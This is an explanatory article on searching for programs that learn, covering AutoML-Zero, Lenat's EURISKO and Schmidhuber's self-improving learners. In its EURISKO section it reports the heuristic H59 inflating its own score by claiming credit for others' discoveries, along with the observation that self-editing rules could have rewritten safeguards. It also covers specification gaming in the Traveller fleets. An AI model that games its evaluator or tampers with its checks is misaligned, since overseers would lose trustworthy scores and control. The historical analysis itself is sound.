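# Program synthesis for machine learning: searching for programs that learn, with and without self-improvement

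## What does it mean to search for a program that does machine learning?

In program synthesis, a person specifies what a program should do, and a computer searches through possible programs until it finds one that does it. Most work in the field targets small, familiar programs, such as ones that sort a list or reformat a column of names. Since the early 1980s, a smaller group of researchers has searched for programs that learn, so the search returns a machine learning method. Some of them also wanted the searching program to improve itself, while others kept it fixed and had it improve only the programs it was searching for. Interest has grown quickly since language models became able to write code. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, describes the discovery of reusable algorithms by language models as the fastest-growing part of its field. It cites a catalogue of more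 than 180 papers, though these cover all kinds of algorithms, not only learning algorithms.

### Examples, specifications and scores

*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) defines program synthesis as finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed as constraints of some kind. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) explains that a synthesiser has to discover how to do the job, which generally means search. A compiler also turns a description into a program, but it applies fixed translation rules on a fixed schedule. The requirement given to a synthesiser is usually a set of input-output examples, a formal specification, or a score.

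Examples are the easiest specification to give. In Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill feature, a user types "Smith, J." beside a cell that holds "John Smith", and Excel finds a small program that makes the same change to the rest of the column. But Gulwani and colleagues point out that millions of programs in Flash Fill's language may fit this one pair, and that most of them miss the user's intent. For example, a program that outputs "Smith, J." for every input fits the pair.

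A formal specification covers every input at once. For sorting, Drămnesc and Jebelean (2019), in *Proof–Based Synthesis of Sorting Algorithms Using Multisets in Theorema*, use this one:

$$\forall X\; \exists V\; \big(\mathcal{M}[V] = \mathcal{M}[X] \;\wedge\; \mathrm{IsSorted}[V]\big)$$

For every list X, there is a sorted list V that contains the same elements, each the same number of times. The system proves this statement and extracts a sorting algorithm from the proof. Different proofs give different algorithms, including quicksort and merge sort.

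It is easy to write a specification for sorting that omits the phrase "each the same number of times". Kneuss, Kuncak and colleagues (2013), in *On Integrating Deductive Synthesis and Verification Systems*, describe a system called Leon that produced a sorting program within five seconds. Their specification compared the contents of lists as sets, which ignore repeats, so the program turns the list 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. They also asked Leon for a function that splits a list into two parts which together hold the original contents. Leon produced a function that returns the whole list and an empty one. When they added that the two lengths must not differ by more than one, the new function returned the whole list twice. They got a useful program only after adding a third condition, on the total length. Every program Leon produced met the requirement as written. When the requirement is a score,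 researchers use the term specification gaming for scoring well in a way that whoever wrote the score did not intend.

A score is a number that measures how well a program does. It might count the examples the program gets right, or measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones or how long it takes to run. The search looks for the best program it can find in the time available, which suits machine learning better than looking for one that simply passes.

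### The two-level problem

A learning algorithm is a program that takes data or experience and returns either a predictor, which maps new inputs to guesses, or a policy, which chooses actions. For example, suppose each task consists of points on a line through the origin, with y = 2x in one task and y = −3x in another. A program that always returns the predictor 2x is perfect on the first task and wrong by 5 at x = 1 on the second, and it doesn't learn, because it ignores its data. A program that estimates the slope from the training points, by dividing the sum of xy by the sum of x², does learn, and it is perfect on both tasks.

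A search that scored its candidates only on the task y = 2x could not distinguish these two programs. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) showed the same problem in a search for whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations. When candidates were scored on a single task, the search found a program with the right weights written into it as constants. When they were scored on a hundred tasks, each needing different weights, it found a program that computes the weights from the data.

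So the search needs many tasks, and the problem has two levels. In symbols:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_{\text{search}}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{search}}} L\big(a(D_t^{\text{train}}),\; D_t^{\text{valid}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of programs that the search may consider, and $\mathcal{T}_{\text{search}}$ is the set of search tasks, the learning problems on which it scores them. Each task $t$ has separate training and validation data. Running program $a$ on the training data produces a predictor, $a(D_t^{\text{train}})$, and the loss, $L$, measures how wrong that predictor is on the validation data. The formula selects the program whose predictors have the lowest average loss across the search tasks. For policies, the search maximises the reward that the policy collects instead of minimising a loss. Real and colleagues instead take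 the median over tasks during the search, which makes the score less sensitive to one odd task.

The inner level is ordinary machine learning, in which one program fits one predictor to one dataset. The outer level chooses the program. The inner level can often follow a gradient, since a small change in a weight makes a small change in the loss. The outer level has no such gradient, since replacing a plus sign with a minus sign may ruin a program or change nothing, so it relies mostly on trying programs and testing how well they learn.

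### How this differs from sorting

A computer can check almost instantly whether a list is sorted correctly, but no predictor for noisy data is correct, and we can only judge whether one is better than another. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that searching for algorithms that surpass human ones requires a measure of how good an algorithm is, whereas solutions to mathematics and coding problems can usually be checked for correctness.

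Testing candidates also takes a lot of computation, because scoring each one requires a full training run on every search task. On very small tasks, a run takes a fraction of a second. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, every test also needs a simulated environment for the agent to act in. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note that experiments in learning whole algorithms from data can take thousands of months of computing time on a TPU, Google's machine learning chip.

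The scores are noisy too. Training usually starts from random numbers and often visits the examples in random order, so the same candidate gets a different score on a second run. A search that takes the highest of many noisy scores selects partly for luck. If a thousand equally good candidates had scores that differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would overstate its program's quality by about 3.2 standard deviations. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error but requires more training.

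Even when its high score isn't due to luck, a program can do well on the search tasks and poorly on others, and this difference matters most in practice. Researchers therefore test the winning program on held-out tasks, which play no part in the search. This tests the learning algorithm on new problems, whereas the usual validation data is used to test a predictor on new examples from the same problem. Goldie and colleagues (2026) complain that benchmarks for automated machine learning research generally omit held-out tasks and grade an algorithm on the same datasets the system developed it for.

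Their own benchmark hides some datasets until the search is over. They tried it with coding agents, which are language models with tools that let them edit and run code over many steps. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, the best agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, trailed standard human-written code by 98 points on the datasets it had worked with and by 146 on the hidden ones. The gap also widened for Devstral2 but narrowed for GPT-OSS 120B, so this only suggests overfitting to the search tasks. All three models date from 2025, so the ratings are dated. The ranking of the discovered algorithms also changed from one dataset to the next, even within a single task, and this finding is less likely to age. The best learning algorithm may depend on the spread of problems, in which case the choice of search tasks is as much a part of the requirement as the formula.

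### Neighbouring ideas

Several better-known activities resemble this search, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. Hyperparameter tuning adjusts the numbers in a learning program without rewriting the program itself. One such number is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction during training. Searches that are allowed to change more than these numbers can still end up only tuning them. Goldie and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which agents that started from complete working code did little besides tune hyperparameters.

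Architecture search goes further and chooses how to connect the layers of a neural network. Experts still do most of the work before the search begins. They design the layers and fix the training method as backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change. Real and colleagues observe that such spaces contain so many good solutions that random guessing often does nearly as well as sophisticated search.

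Training a learned optimiser is closer to searching for a program that does machine learning. The optimiser is typically a small neural network that receives the gradients of a larger network and outputs changes to the larger network's weights. It does part of what a learning algorithm does, but the search for it adjusts numbers instead of writing code, and the result is hard to read. Real and colleagues argue that an optimiser written as an equation or a program can be easier to interpret and to apply to new problems. However, in the 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues found that symbolic forms scale badly to algorithms that take many inputs or carry a memory from step to step.

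*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an online essay, would put all of deep learning under this heading. It hypothesizes that ordinary training succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. Its strongest example is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 and was found to do so with trigonometric identities. The essay concedes that gradient descent is "nothing like enumerative search over discrete programs". Even if the hypothesis is true, training in that example finds a method for adding, which is a predictor. The search in the two-level formula is for a program that builds predictors, and it covers only programs that people can read as text.

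### The searcher, and whether it can change

A candidate is one program that the search proposes and tests. The proposer writes new candidates, and the evaluator runs each one and gives it a score. The searcher consists of the proposer, the evaluator, and the rule for which candidates to keep. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes the modern version, in which a language model is the proposer, and notes that the search therefore covers only the programs the model tends to write, a small part of all possible programs.

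Before language models, the usual proposer was random mutation, used in a method called evolutionary search. The searcher keeps a population of programs, perhaps a few hundred. It draws a handful at random, copies the one with the best score, and makes a random change to the copy, such as deleting an instruction, altering a constant, or making an operation read from a different place in memory. The evaluator scores the altered copy, which joins the population, and the oldest program is removed. This cycle often repeats millions of times. Many versions also use crossover, which swaps pieces between two programs. The procedure doesn't require knowing why a program works. Evolutionary search does better than blind guessing mainly when half-good programs score higher than bad ones, because the half-good programs then survive long enough for later mutations to build on them.

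A searcher is itself a program, so in principle it could change its own code. A fixed searcher changes only its candidates, while its proposer, evaluator and selection rule stay the same throughout the search. A self-editing searcher can also rewrite some of its own code. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO (1983), whose if-then rules, or heuristics, could modify one another, was an early attempt at this, and Jürgen Schmidhuber pursued the same goal in his 1987 thesis.

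Self-editing is attractive because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next. This is not guaranteed, since an edit can also make the searcher worse. The system may also be able to edit only part of itself. For example, a present-day coding agent might be able to rewrite its scaffold, the ordinary code that supplies a language model with prompts, tools and a control loop, but not the model's weights or the evaluator.

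Real and colleagues write that Lenat and Schmidhuber proposed to search for "programs that improve themselves". AutoML-Zero shares the goal of finding learning algorithms, but Real and colleagues "have dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". A self-reflexive searcher can change parts of itself. AutoML-Zero is fixed, so it can discover a better way to learn but can't use that discovery to change how it searches.

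People can, however, use a fixed searcher's results to build the next searcher. Suppose a search finds a better optimiser, engineers train a new language model with it, and that model then proposes candidate programs in the next search. Improvements feed back into the search through human decisions, at the pace of a development cycle, even though no program has edited itself.

Some systems are harder to classify. In the 2026 paper, Goldie and colleagues had one language model rewrite the instructions of a coding agent that designs learning algorithms, guided by the agent's results. When the rewriting model saw thirty different tasks instead of one, the agent's rating on hidden datasets rose from 965 to 1067. The agent is a searcher and it improved, but the rewriting model never changed, so the whole system is a fixed searcher whose candidates are instructions for another searcher. The agent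 would have been self-editing if it had rewritten its own instructions.

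## How did EURISKO try to improve its own rules, and what did it achieve?

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford to look for interesting ideas in mathematics. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) treats mathematical discovery as a heuristic search, in which rules of thumb select what to try next. The program started with concepts from elementary set theory and 243 of these rules, or heuristics. Its computer had 256k of memory, and the Lisp system alone took up more than half of that, according to the notes to white-flame's copy of the code, *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. AM nevertheless reached numbers, multiplication and primes, and it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

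### Mutating short programs

AM defined each concept by a predicate, a short program that answers yes or no. The predicate for "set of sets", for example, checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was too. To generalise this concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places, which gives a working test for a list of lists. It then assumed that the new predicate stood for some mathematical idea, and looked for examples and for patterns among them.

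In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat concluded that AM had really been searching through small Lisp predicates, and that this happened to work for mathematics. The Lisp programming language has its roots in mathematical logic, so many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two to write in it, and a small change to one often produces another useful one. In this light, he wrote, it looks "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

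In *Discovery Systems* (1986), Ken Haase, who rebuilt parts of Lenat's programs at MIT, traces how AM got from sets to numbers. AM had a predicate that tested whether two lists were equal, and had loosened it into one that tested whether they had the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a way to convert lists so that any two of the same length would become equal. The solution was to replace every element with the symbol T, so that both a, b, c and x, y, z become T, T, T. Lists of Ts behave like counting numbers, since joining a list of two to a list of three gives a list of five. AM called them BAGS-OF-Ts, and Lenat renamed them "Numbers".

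CANONIZE never worked again. Haase (1987), in a second paper called *Discovery Systems*, argues that this was inevitable. The heuristic could recognise only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting elements, and its first success had produced lists of identical Ts, which have almost no structure for it to recognise.

AM as a whole became less productive in a similar way. As it built new concepts from earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them seldom produced anything useful. Lenat thought at the time that AM needed new heuristics for the fields it had entered, and in 1976 he began planning a program to find them.

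### Why the method failed on heuristics

Lenat tried treating heuristics as one more subject and letting AM's rules work on each other, but "time after time, the results were terrible". Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, both large blocks of Lisp code, often over a page long. Random changes often turn a two-line test into another sensible test, but in code that long they usually cause an error.

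Lenat didn't consider changing the language of the rules until 1979. He and his colleagues then began to replace the IF and THEN parts with dozens of narrower parts, called slots. Many rules finished by printing something, for example, so they created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the print commands into it and left out the details the commands shared. They did the same for other categories of test and action. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from about 60 lines to 3, and the old mutation operators again produced a high percentage of useful rules.

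The operators that had failed began to work once people had rewritten the material they operated on. A program gains little from being able to edit its own rules while nearly every edit breaks something, and EURISKO needed people to get past that stage. Later it did some of this rewriting itself, defining on average one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. During its work on computer chip design, for example, a slot called Parts filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, so EURISKO split it into separate slots for gates, wires and other components.

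### Units, Worth and agendas

EURISKO kept its knowledge in units, which are records made up of slots. One unit described the energy gun from a space-battle game that EURISKO played. Some of its slots placed the gun in the hierarchy of concepts (as a kind of weapon), and others gave facts about the gun or about the unit itself, such as who created the unit and when.

Two of the slots held scores from 0 to 1000. The first, Worth, measured how useful energy guns are on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to them. The second, MyWorth, measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO's own research. It fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO tried and failed to find analogies between the gun and other weapons. Heuristics also had Worth scores, which helped the program choose which rules to run.

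A heuristic was also a unit. It typically had a quick test in a slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant, a slower and more careful test in IfTrulyRelevant, and several slots for actions, such as defining a new concept or proposing a conjecture. Units also represented the kinds of slot and the main control loop, so in principle EURISKO's heuristics could change almost any part of the program.

The program ran three nested loops, each of which selected something, carried it out and reviewed the result. The outer loop selected a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for anywhere from minutes to, in rare cases, days of computing time. Lenat wanted the program to persist because discoveries tend to come in bursts, and a researcher who drops a subject at the first lull finds only superficial things.

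Each topic had an agenda, a ranked list of tasks with reasons for doing each one. The middle loop took the top task, such as "find some examples of prime palindromes", and checked whether its reasons still held. Reasons often become outdated but rarely get stronger while a task waits, so if the top task still outranked the second, EURISKO could start on it without rechecking the rest. A task that failed usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

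The inner loop selected heuristics and ran them. EURISKO found them by starting from the concept named in the task and moving up to more general concepts, collecting the heuristics attached to each. This kept the set small. The most general heuristics, such as "generate and test", rarely produced anything, so their Worth was low.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) explains the reasoning behind this design. A discoverer gathers examples, looks for patterns, tests hypotheses, and defines new terms that make the useful hypotheses shorter to state. AM already worked roughly this way, and for EURISKO Lenat added two rarer steps, forming new heuristics from experience and revising the representation itself. Heuristics guide every step, including these two.

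### How one rule changed

Lenat describes one attempt by EURISKO to improve a rule, a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and EURISKO had a rule that an operator with many successes is worth generalising. Heuristics counted as operators, so this rule created a task to generalise H12. Another rule then changed the main connective in H12's quick test from AND to OR. The new version, H12′, passed the test if any one of the conditions held, instead of needing all of them.

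EURISKO then monitored H12′. It passed the quick test much more often than H12 but passed the full test no more often, and its quick test was no faster. A quick test is meant to screen out hopeless cases with little computation, so loosening it helps only if it has been screening out good ones. H12's quick test had not been doing that, so the change only added work.

EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake:

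- never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic;
- never generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic;
- never change the main connective in a slot.

Many rules fit a single failure, just as many programs fit a single example in Flash Fill, and most of those rules were bound to be wrong or too general. EURISKO therefore applied each rule only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The first rule and a variant of the second did well enough to be kept permanently.

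*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", and here the hindsight was about the search itself. EURISKO had become slightly better at editing its own rules, which is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. But the lesson only ruled out one kind of bad edit and didn't help EURISKO find good ones.

Improving rules was also slow. EURISKO put the heuristics that can operate on other heuristics in a separate category, mainly for aesthetic reasons, and kept the category because it detected that running them on rules usually took much longer than running them on ordinary concepts. Lenat explains that testing a rule can require using it to create and test a dozen concepts, which takes about ten times the effort of testing one concept. Scoring a learning algorithm is slow for the same reason.

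### A fleet for a trillion credits

EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships with a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 units to EURISKO by hand to describe the game. Three years later, he told the journalist George Johnson that he "never did actually play Traveller by hand".

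Lenat gave the program a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each carrying one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own mathematical model that a fleet of about twenty giant ships was best. EURISKO changed the number, size and equipment of the ships, simulated battles between the fleets, and compared winners with losers. It then formed general rules that would have favoured the winner, checked them against recorded battles, and used the rules that passed to guide further changes. The changes were random at first, but EURISKO soon had rules favouring more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour.

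EURISKO's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy's twenty ships sank about fifteen of them in the first exchange of fire and lost five. The enemy was losing a much larger share of its firepower than EURISKO was, so after four exchanges EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new fleet from EURISKO won again.

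Designing these fleets took about 1,300 hours of computing time on Xerox Lisp machines. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked, which made him part of the evaluator in this report's terms. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some of them and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

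Many of EURISKO's findings were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so that the first hit left 100 and the ship could still fight at full strength. Another ship was so small and agile that the enemy couldn't hit it, and the rules allowed a losing side to keep it in front while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs. This was specification gaming, but Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and loopholes were as useful for that as insights. He conceded that little of what EURISKO found would apply to real navies.

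EURISKO's victories are weak evidence for its more unusual features, because Lenat reports no run on this task with the heuristics switched off. A plainer search might have found the same fleets. Lenat argued that the space was far too large for systematic or random methods, since each ship had about 50 parameters with about 10 values each, giving roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships. But evolutionary search doesn't need to visit every design if partial progress raises the score, as it does in simulated battles.

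The 1982 win is better evidence. The game's new rules had made many of the best designs illegal, but EURISKO's own general rules about the game mostly still applied. One was that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme without reaching it. This rule quickly led EURISKO to a ship with practically no defence, which played a key part in the new fleet. A rule from the first search therefore seems to have made the second one faster, though nobody timed a search without it.

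Lenat does describe a direct comparison in another subject, a simulation of evolving animals. The animals made almost no progress with random mutation but improved rapidly with the heuristics, though he gives no figures for the difference. The program learned which changes belong together, and one offspring got thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation.

### Mathematics and circuits

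In mathematics, EURISKO started from about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics that Lenat and two colleagues had condensed from AM's 243. After about 500 hours of computing, it had considered another thousand concepts. It scored 200 of them as interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. These included 11 valuable new heuristics, roughly one for every 45 hours, and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

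One of the 11 rules was that if an inverse function is going to be used even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO derived this from experience with multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, finding all the factorisations of a number, which is slow. The rule is useful for a program with limited time, and Lenat remarks that EURISKO would have run better with it from the beginning. But EURISKO found none of the powerful new heuristics he had hoped for in set theory or number theory. He suspected that centuries of mathematicians had left little to find by such shallow methods, or that he had organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

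EURISKO got better results on a less explored subject when Lenat and James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, used it to design components for three-dimensional computer chips. It found a compact device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time, as well as some rules for laying out such chips. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took ten times as much computing as designing the fleets.

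EURISKO's new heuristics were parts of a learning algorithm, since they changed how the program learned from later experience, but none of these discoveries was a complete one. Because the heuristics changed EURISKO itself, it could use them immediately, but a bad rule also took effect immediately.

### When the rules rewrote the program

Lenat had stored the control loop as units so that EURISKO could improve it, but its attempts to modify the control code "always resulted in bugs". Lenat blamed the program's inadequate grasp of programming and of learning. The units were useful in other ways, such as letting EURISKO detect rules whose quick test ran more slowly than their full test, which happened many times with rules it had written itself.

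Smaller edits went a little better. Lisp has two equality tests, EQ and EQUAL, and EQ is faster but stricter. EURISKO conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A few replacements were improvements, but most introduced bugs. It later defined the set of things for which the two tests always agree, which Lisp programmers call atoms. It then found a way to overwrite part of atoms' internal data, which could wreck the Lisp environment it was running in. Lenat reports that this was hard to prevent.

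Another problem was harder to see because the program appeared to be doing well. One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat's group was excited but couldn't work out what made the rule so good. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever some rule made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The scoring system then rewarded H59 for conjectures it had contributed nothing to.

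H59 changed a record used to calculate Worth, which had the same effect as changing the code that calculated it. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly difficult to stop. The rules had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard written in it. His group eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. EURISKO could still edit its heuristics, but not this part of the searcher. Lenat doesn't say what the protected code contained or how well it worked. Self-editing systems still face the problem it addressed.

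Another bug arose during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", when EURISKO produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO eliminated, which fixed the bug. If EURISKO had happened to work through its rules in a different order, it might have deleted every rule it had learned.

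### Criticism and the long wait for a replication

The first detailed criticism was of AM. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate a habit in artificial intelligence research of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance" and argued that such work gives others no stable base to build on. Lenat's description of the program may have been part of the problem. The blog post *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, on Paraprogramming Dispatches, says that he used informal pseudocode, which led to misunderstandings among his critics.

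Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), explaining why AM had succeeded and why new heuristics had been so difficult to find. Much of their explanation concerned representation, the match between how a program writes its concepts and what the concepts mean. They also asked where the meaning of a machine's discoveries lies. This is a fair question, because AM produced the bags of Ts as a class of lists with some interesting properties, and Lenat was the one who recognised them as numbers.

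Haase thought the explanation from Lisp was correct but incomplete. He calculated that multiplication was one step from AM's starting definitions and finding divisors was only five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. He was impressed that AM turned its findings into new concepts, such as numbers and primes, and searched further from those. He was more doubtful about using heuristics to improve other heuristics. He thought this had largely failed to cure AM's decline, and that EURISKO had moved towards general principles that worked in many subjects. He still thought rules about rules were needed to keep a search productive once it was running.

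Haase also came closest to an independent test. He built a prototype that copied most of EURISKO's control structure and representation, and it reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. He also spent some hours using EURISKO itself at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. This makes it hard to believe that Lenat's programs were a sham, but the tournament fleets, the circuits and most of the new heuristics still have no outside confirmation.

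Researchers disagreed about whether Lenat had followed up adequately on his results. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase saw Lenat's later work as an unusually serious follow-up in a field where most projects end after a few examples. Lenat did return to his failures and explain them, and the shrinking of the slots is a real result. But he kept EURISKO's code to himself, so other people couldn't check his explanations.

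A quarter of a century later, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, called on readers to rebuild the program. The poster knew of nobody who had confirmed EURISKO's results or even seriously tried. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that he was glad the source code was unpublished. Another commenter read Lenat's papers for half an hour and still couldn't tell what the main loop looked like.

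Lenat said in later years that he had no copy of AM or EURISKO. Both programs turned up in November 2023, a few months after his death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching for some file names printed in Lenat's thesis and finding them in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Lenat's files, which included AM, EURISKO and material related to Traveller, had been behind a password while he was alive.

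White_Flame reports that a programmer known as seveno4 then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" on Medley, a revived version of the Interlisp system Lenat had written it for. The *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* mentions EURISKO among its community projects. The instructions in seveno4's *EURISKO* explain how to compile the program, start it and control how much it prints, so anyone can now run it.

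These runs show that the surviving code is complete enough to compile and run, but they haven't yet shown that it makes the discoveries Lenat reported. seveno4 lists no results, and nobody appears to have published a reproduction of the fleets, the mathematics or the circuits. The recovered files may also differ from the version that won the tournaments, which ran on Xerox machines. If the Traveller files are complete, someone could repeat the 1981 search with the heuristics on and off, and without anyone removing bad rules each morning.

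## How did later designs let a learner rewrite its own way of learning?

EURISKO edited its own rules, but Lenat went through them by hand and removed the bad ones. A system that improves its own way of learning without such help needs an automatic test of whether a change was an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has worked on this problem since he was a student in Munich in the 1980s. In his best-known designs, the learner keeps a change either because its rewards rose afterwards or because it proved beforehand that the change would be beneficial.

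### Evolution applied to its own operators

In 1986 Schmidhuber and two collaborators used evolutionary search to find programs for simple tasks. They made new programs from old ones with the usual mutation and crossover operators. Schmidhuber thought these operators were trivial, so he looked for a way to evolve them too. His diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), treats every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it.

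One design in the thesis, meta-evolution, uses a hierarchy of populations. Programs at the bottom try to solve the task. Programs on the second level take a bottom-level program and return an altered copy, as mutation and crossover normally do, and they score well if the altered copies do well. Programs on the third level alter those on the second, and more levels can be added. But the number of tests grows quickly with each level. If judging one second-level program takes a hundred altered copies, judging one on the third level takes ten thousand, and one on the fourth takes a million.

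Schmidhuber came to find the separate levels unnatural, and another design in the thesis, PSALMs ("prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms"), merges them. It uses a single language in which programs can extend and change the system they belong to, including the parts that make the changes, while rewards push the system to organise itself. He built a simple version, but he concedes in the thesis that the results show no concrete case of self-reference and that computers of the time were much too weak to make one likely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) calls these the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement and estimates that computing then cost about a hundred million times what it costs today.

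Faster computers alone wouldn't have solved the problem. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994, revised January 1995), Schmidhuber admits that the thesis had no convincing way to assign credit, meaning to work out which earlier changes contributed to a later success. EURISKO's rule H59 had exploited a weakness of this kind by adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

### The case against fixed operators

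The 1995 revision also gives his argument for self-reference. Ordinary genetic programming, an evolutionary search over programs, can improve its programs but is limited to the mutation and crossover operators it began with. Suppose that, on some task, changing a loop condition nearly always ruins a program, while changing a constant often helps. A search with fixed operators would keep making both changes at the same rate throughout. A search that could rewrite how it proposes changes might learn to avoid changing loop conditions, much as EURISKO learned not to replace AND with OR.

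Schmidhuber concedes that this freedom gives the system more to search through, because it has to search for learning strategies as well as solutions. On small tasks, a person can often build enough knowledge into a conventional algorithm for it to outperform a self-referential one easily. He expects self-reference to be worthwhile only over long runs, and only in environments with regularities that the system can discover and its designer didn't know about.

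Fixed operators waste effort, as the argument shows, but there are simpler remedies than full self-reference. Evolutionary methods from the 1970s already adjusted their own mutation rates by a fixed rule. A self-editing searcher can invent kinds of adjustment that nobody planned for, but then it needs a way to determine which ones are useful.

### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber's method measures reward over time and undoes the changes that didn't help. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner whose program is a row of cells. Each cell has a probability for every instruction it might hold. The learner moves along the row, draws an instruction from each cell and carries it out.

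Most instructions do arithmetic or act on the environment. But one, IncProb, raises the probability of a chosen instruction in a chosen cell, and this is the only way the system learns. IncProb also has a probability in the cells, so the system can change how often it learns and where it makes its changes. All the probabilities start equal, which makes the first changes random. None can fall below 0.001, so the system can always choose any instruction again.

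The success-story algorithm then decides which changes to keep:

1. Before changing any probabilities, the learner saves the old values on a stack.
2. At each checkpoint, it calculates its average reward per time step since the latest marker on the stack. It does the same for the marker before that, or for the whole run if there isn't one.
3. If the rate since the latest marker is higher, it keeps its changes and adds a new marker, which records the time and the total reward so far.
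4. If the rate isn't higher, it restores the values it saved after that marker, removes the marker and returns to step 2. Once no markers are left, it adds a new one and carries on.

If $R(t)$ is the total reward up to time $t$, and $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_k$ are the times of the older markers that survive the checkpoint, then the following holds:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

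Each surviving marker therefore begins a period with a higher reward rate than the period that began at the previous marker.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A learner places markers at steps 100, 200 and 300, and makes one change after each: A, B and C. It earns 10 points in the first hundred steps, then 20, then 30, then 20. At step 400 it has 80 points, and the rates are:

| Measured from | Reward since | Steps since | Reward per step |
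|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 80 | 400 | 0.200 |
| Change A | 70 | 300 | 0.233 |
| Change B | 50 | 200 | 0.250 |
| Change C | 20 | 100 | 0.200 |

The rate since C is lower than the rate since B, so the learner undoes C. It then compares B with A, finds that B's rate is higher, and keeps both.

Now suppose C did more damage, and the learner earned only 5 points in the last hundred steps. The rate is 0.05 since C, 0.175 since B, and 0.183 since A. The learner undoes C and then B as well, although its earnings had gone up by half after B. It keeps A because the rate for the whole run is lower, at 0.163.

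This happens because the algorithm evaluates a change by everything that follows it. That is useful when a change helps only through later ones, for example by improving how they are chosen. But a bad change can also cause an earlier good one to be undone, and a useless change can survive because a good one came soon after. Schmidhuber accepts this as the ordinary risk of learning from a single, unrepeatable run, and notes that the learner can still reverse a useless change later.

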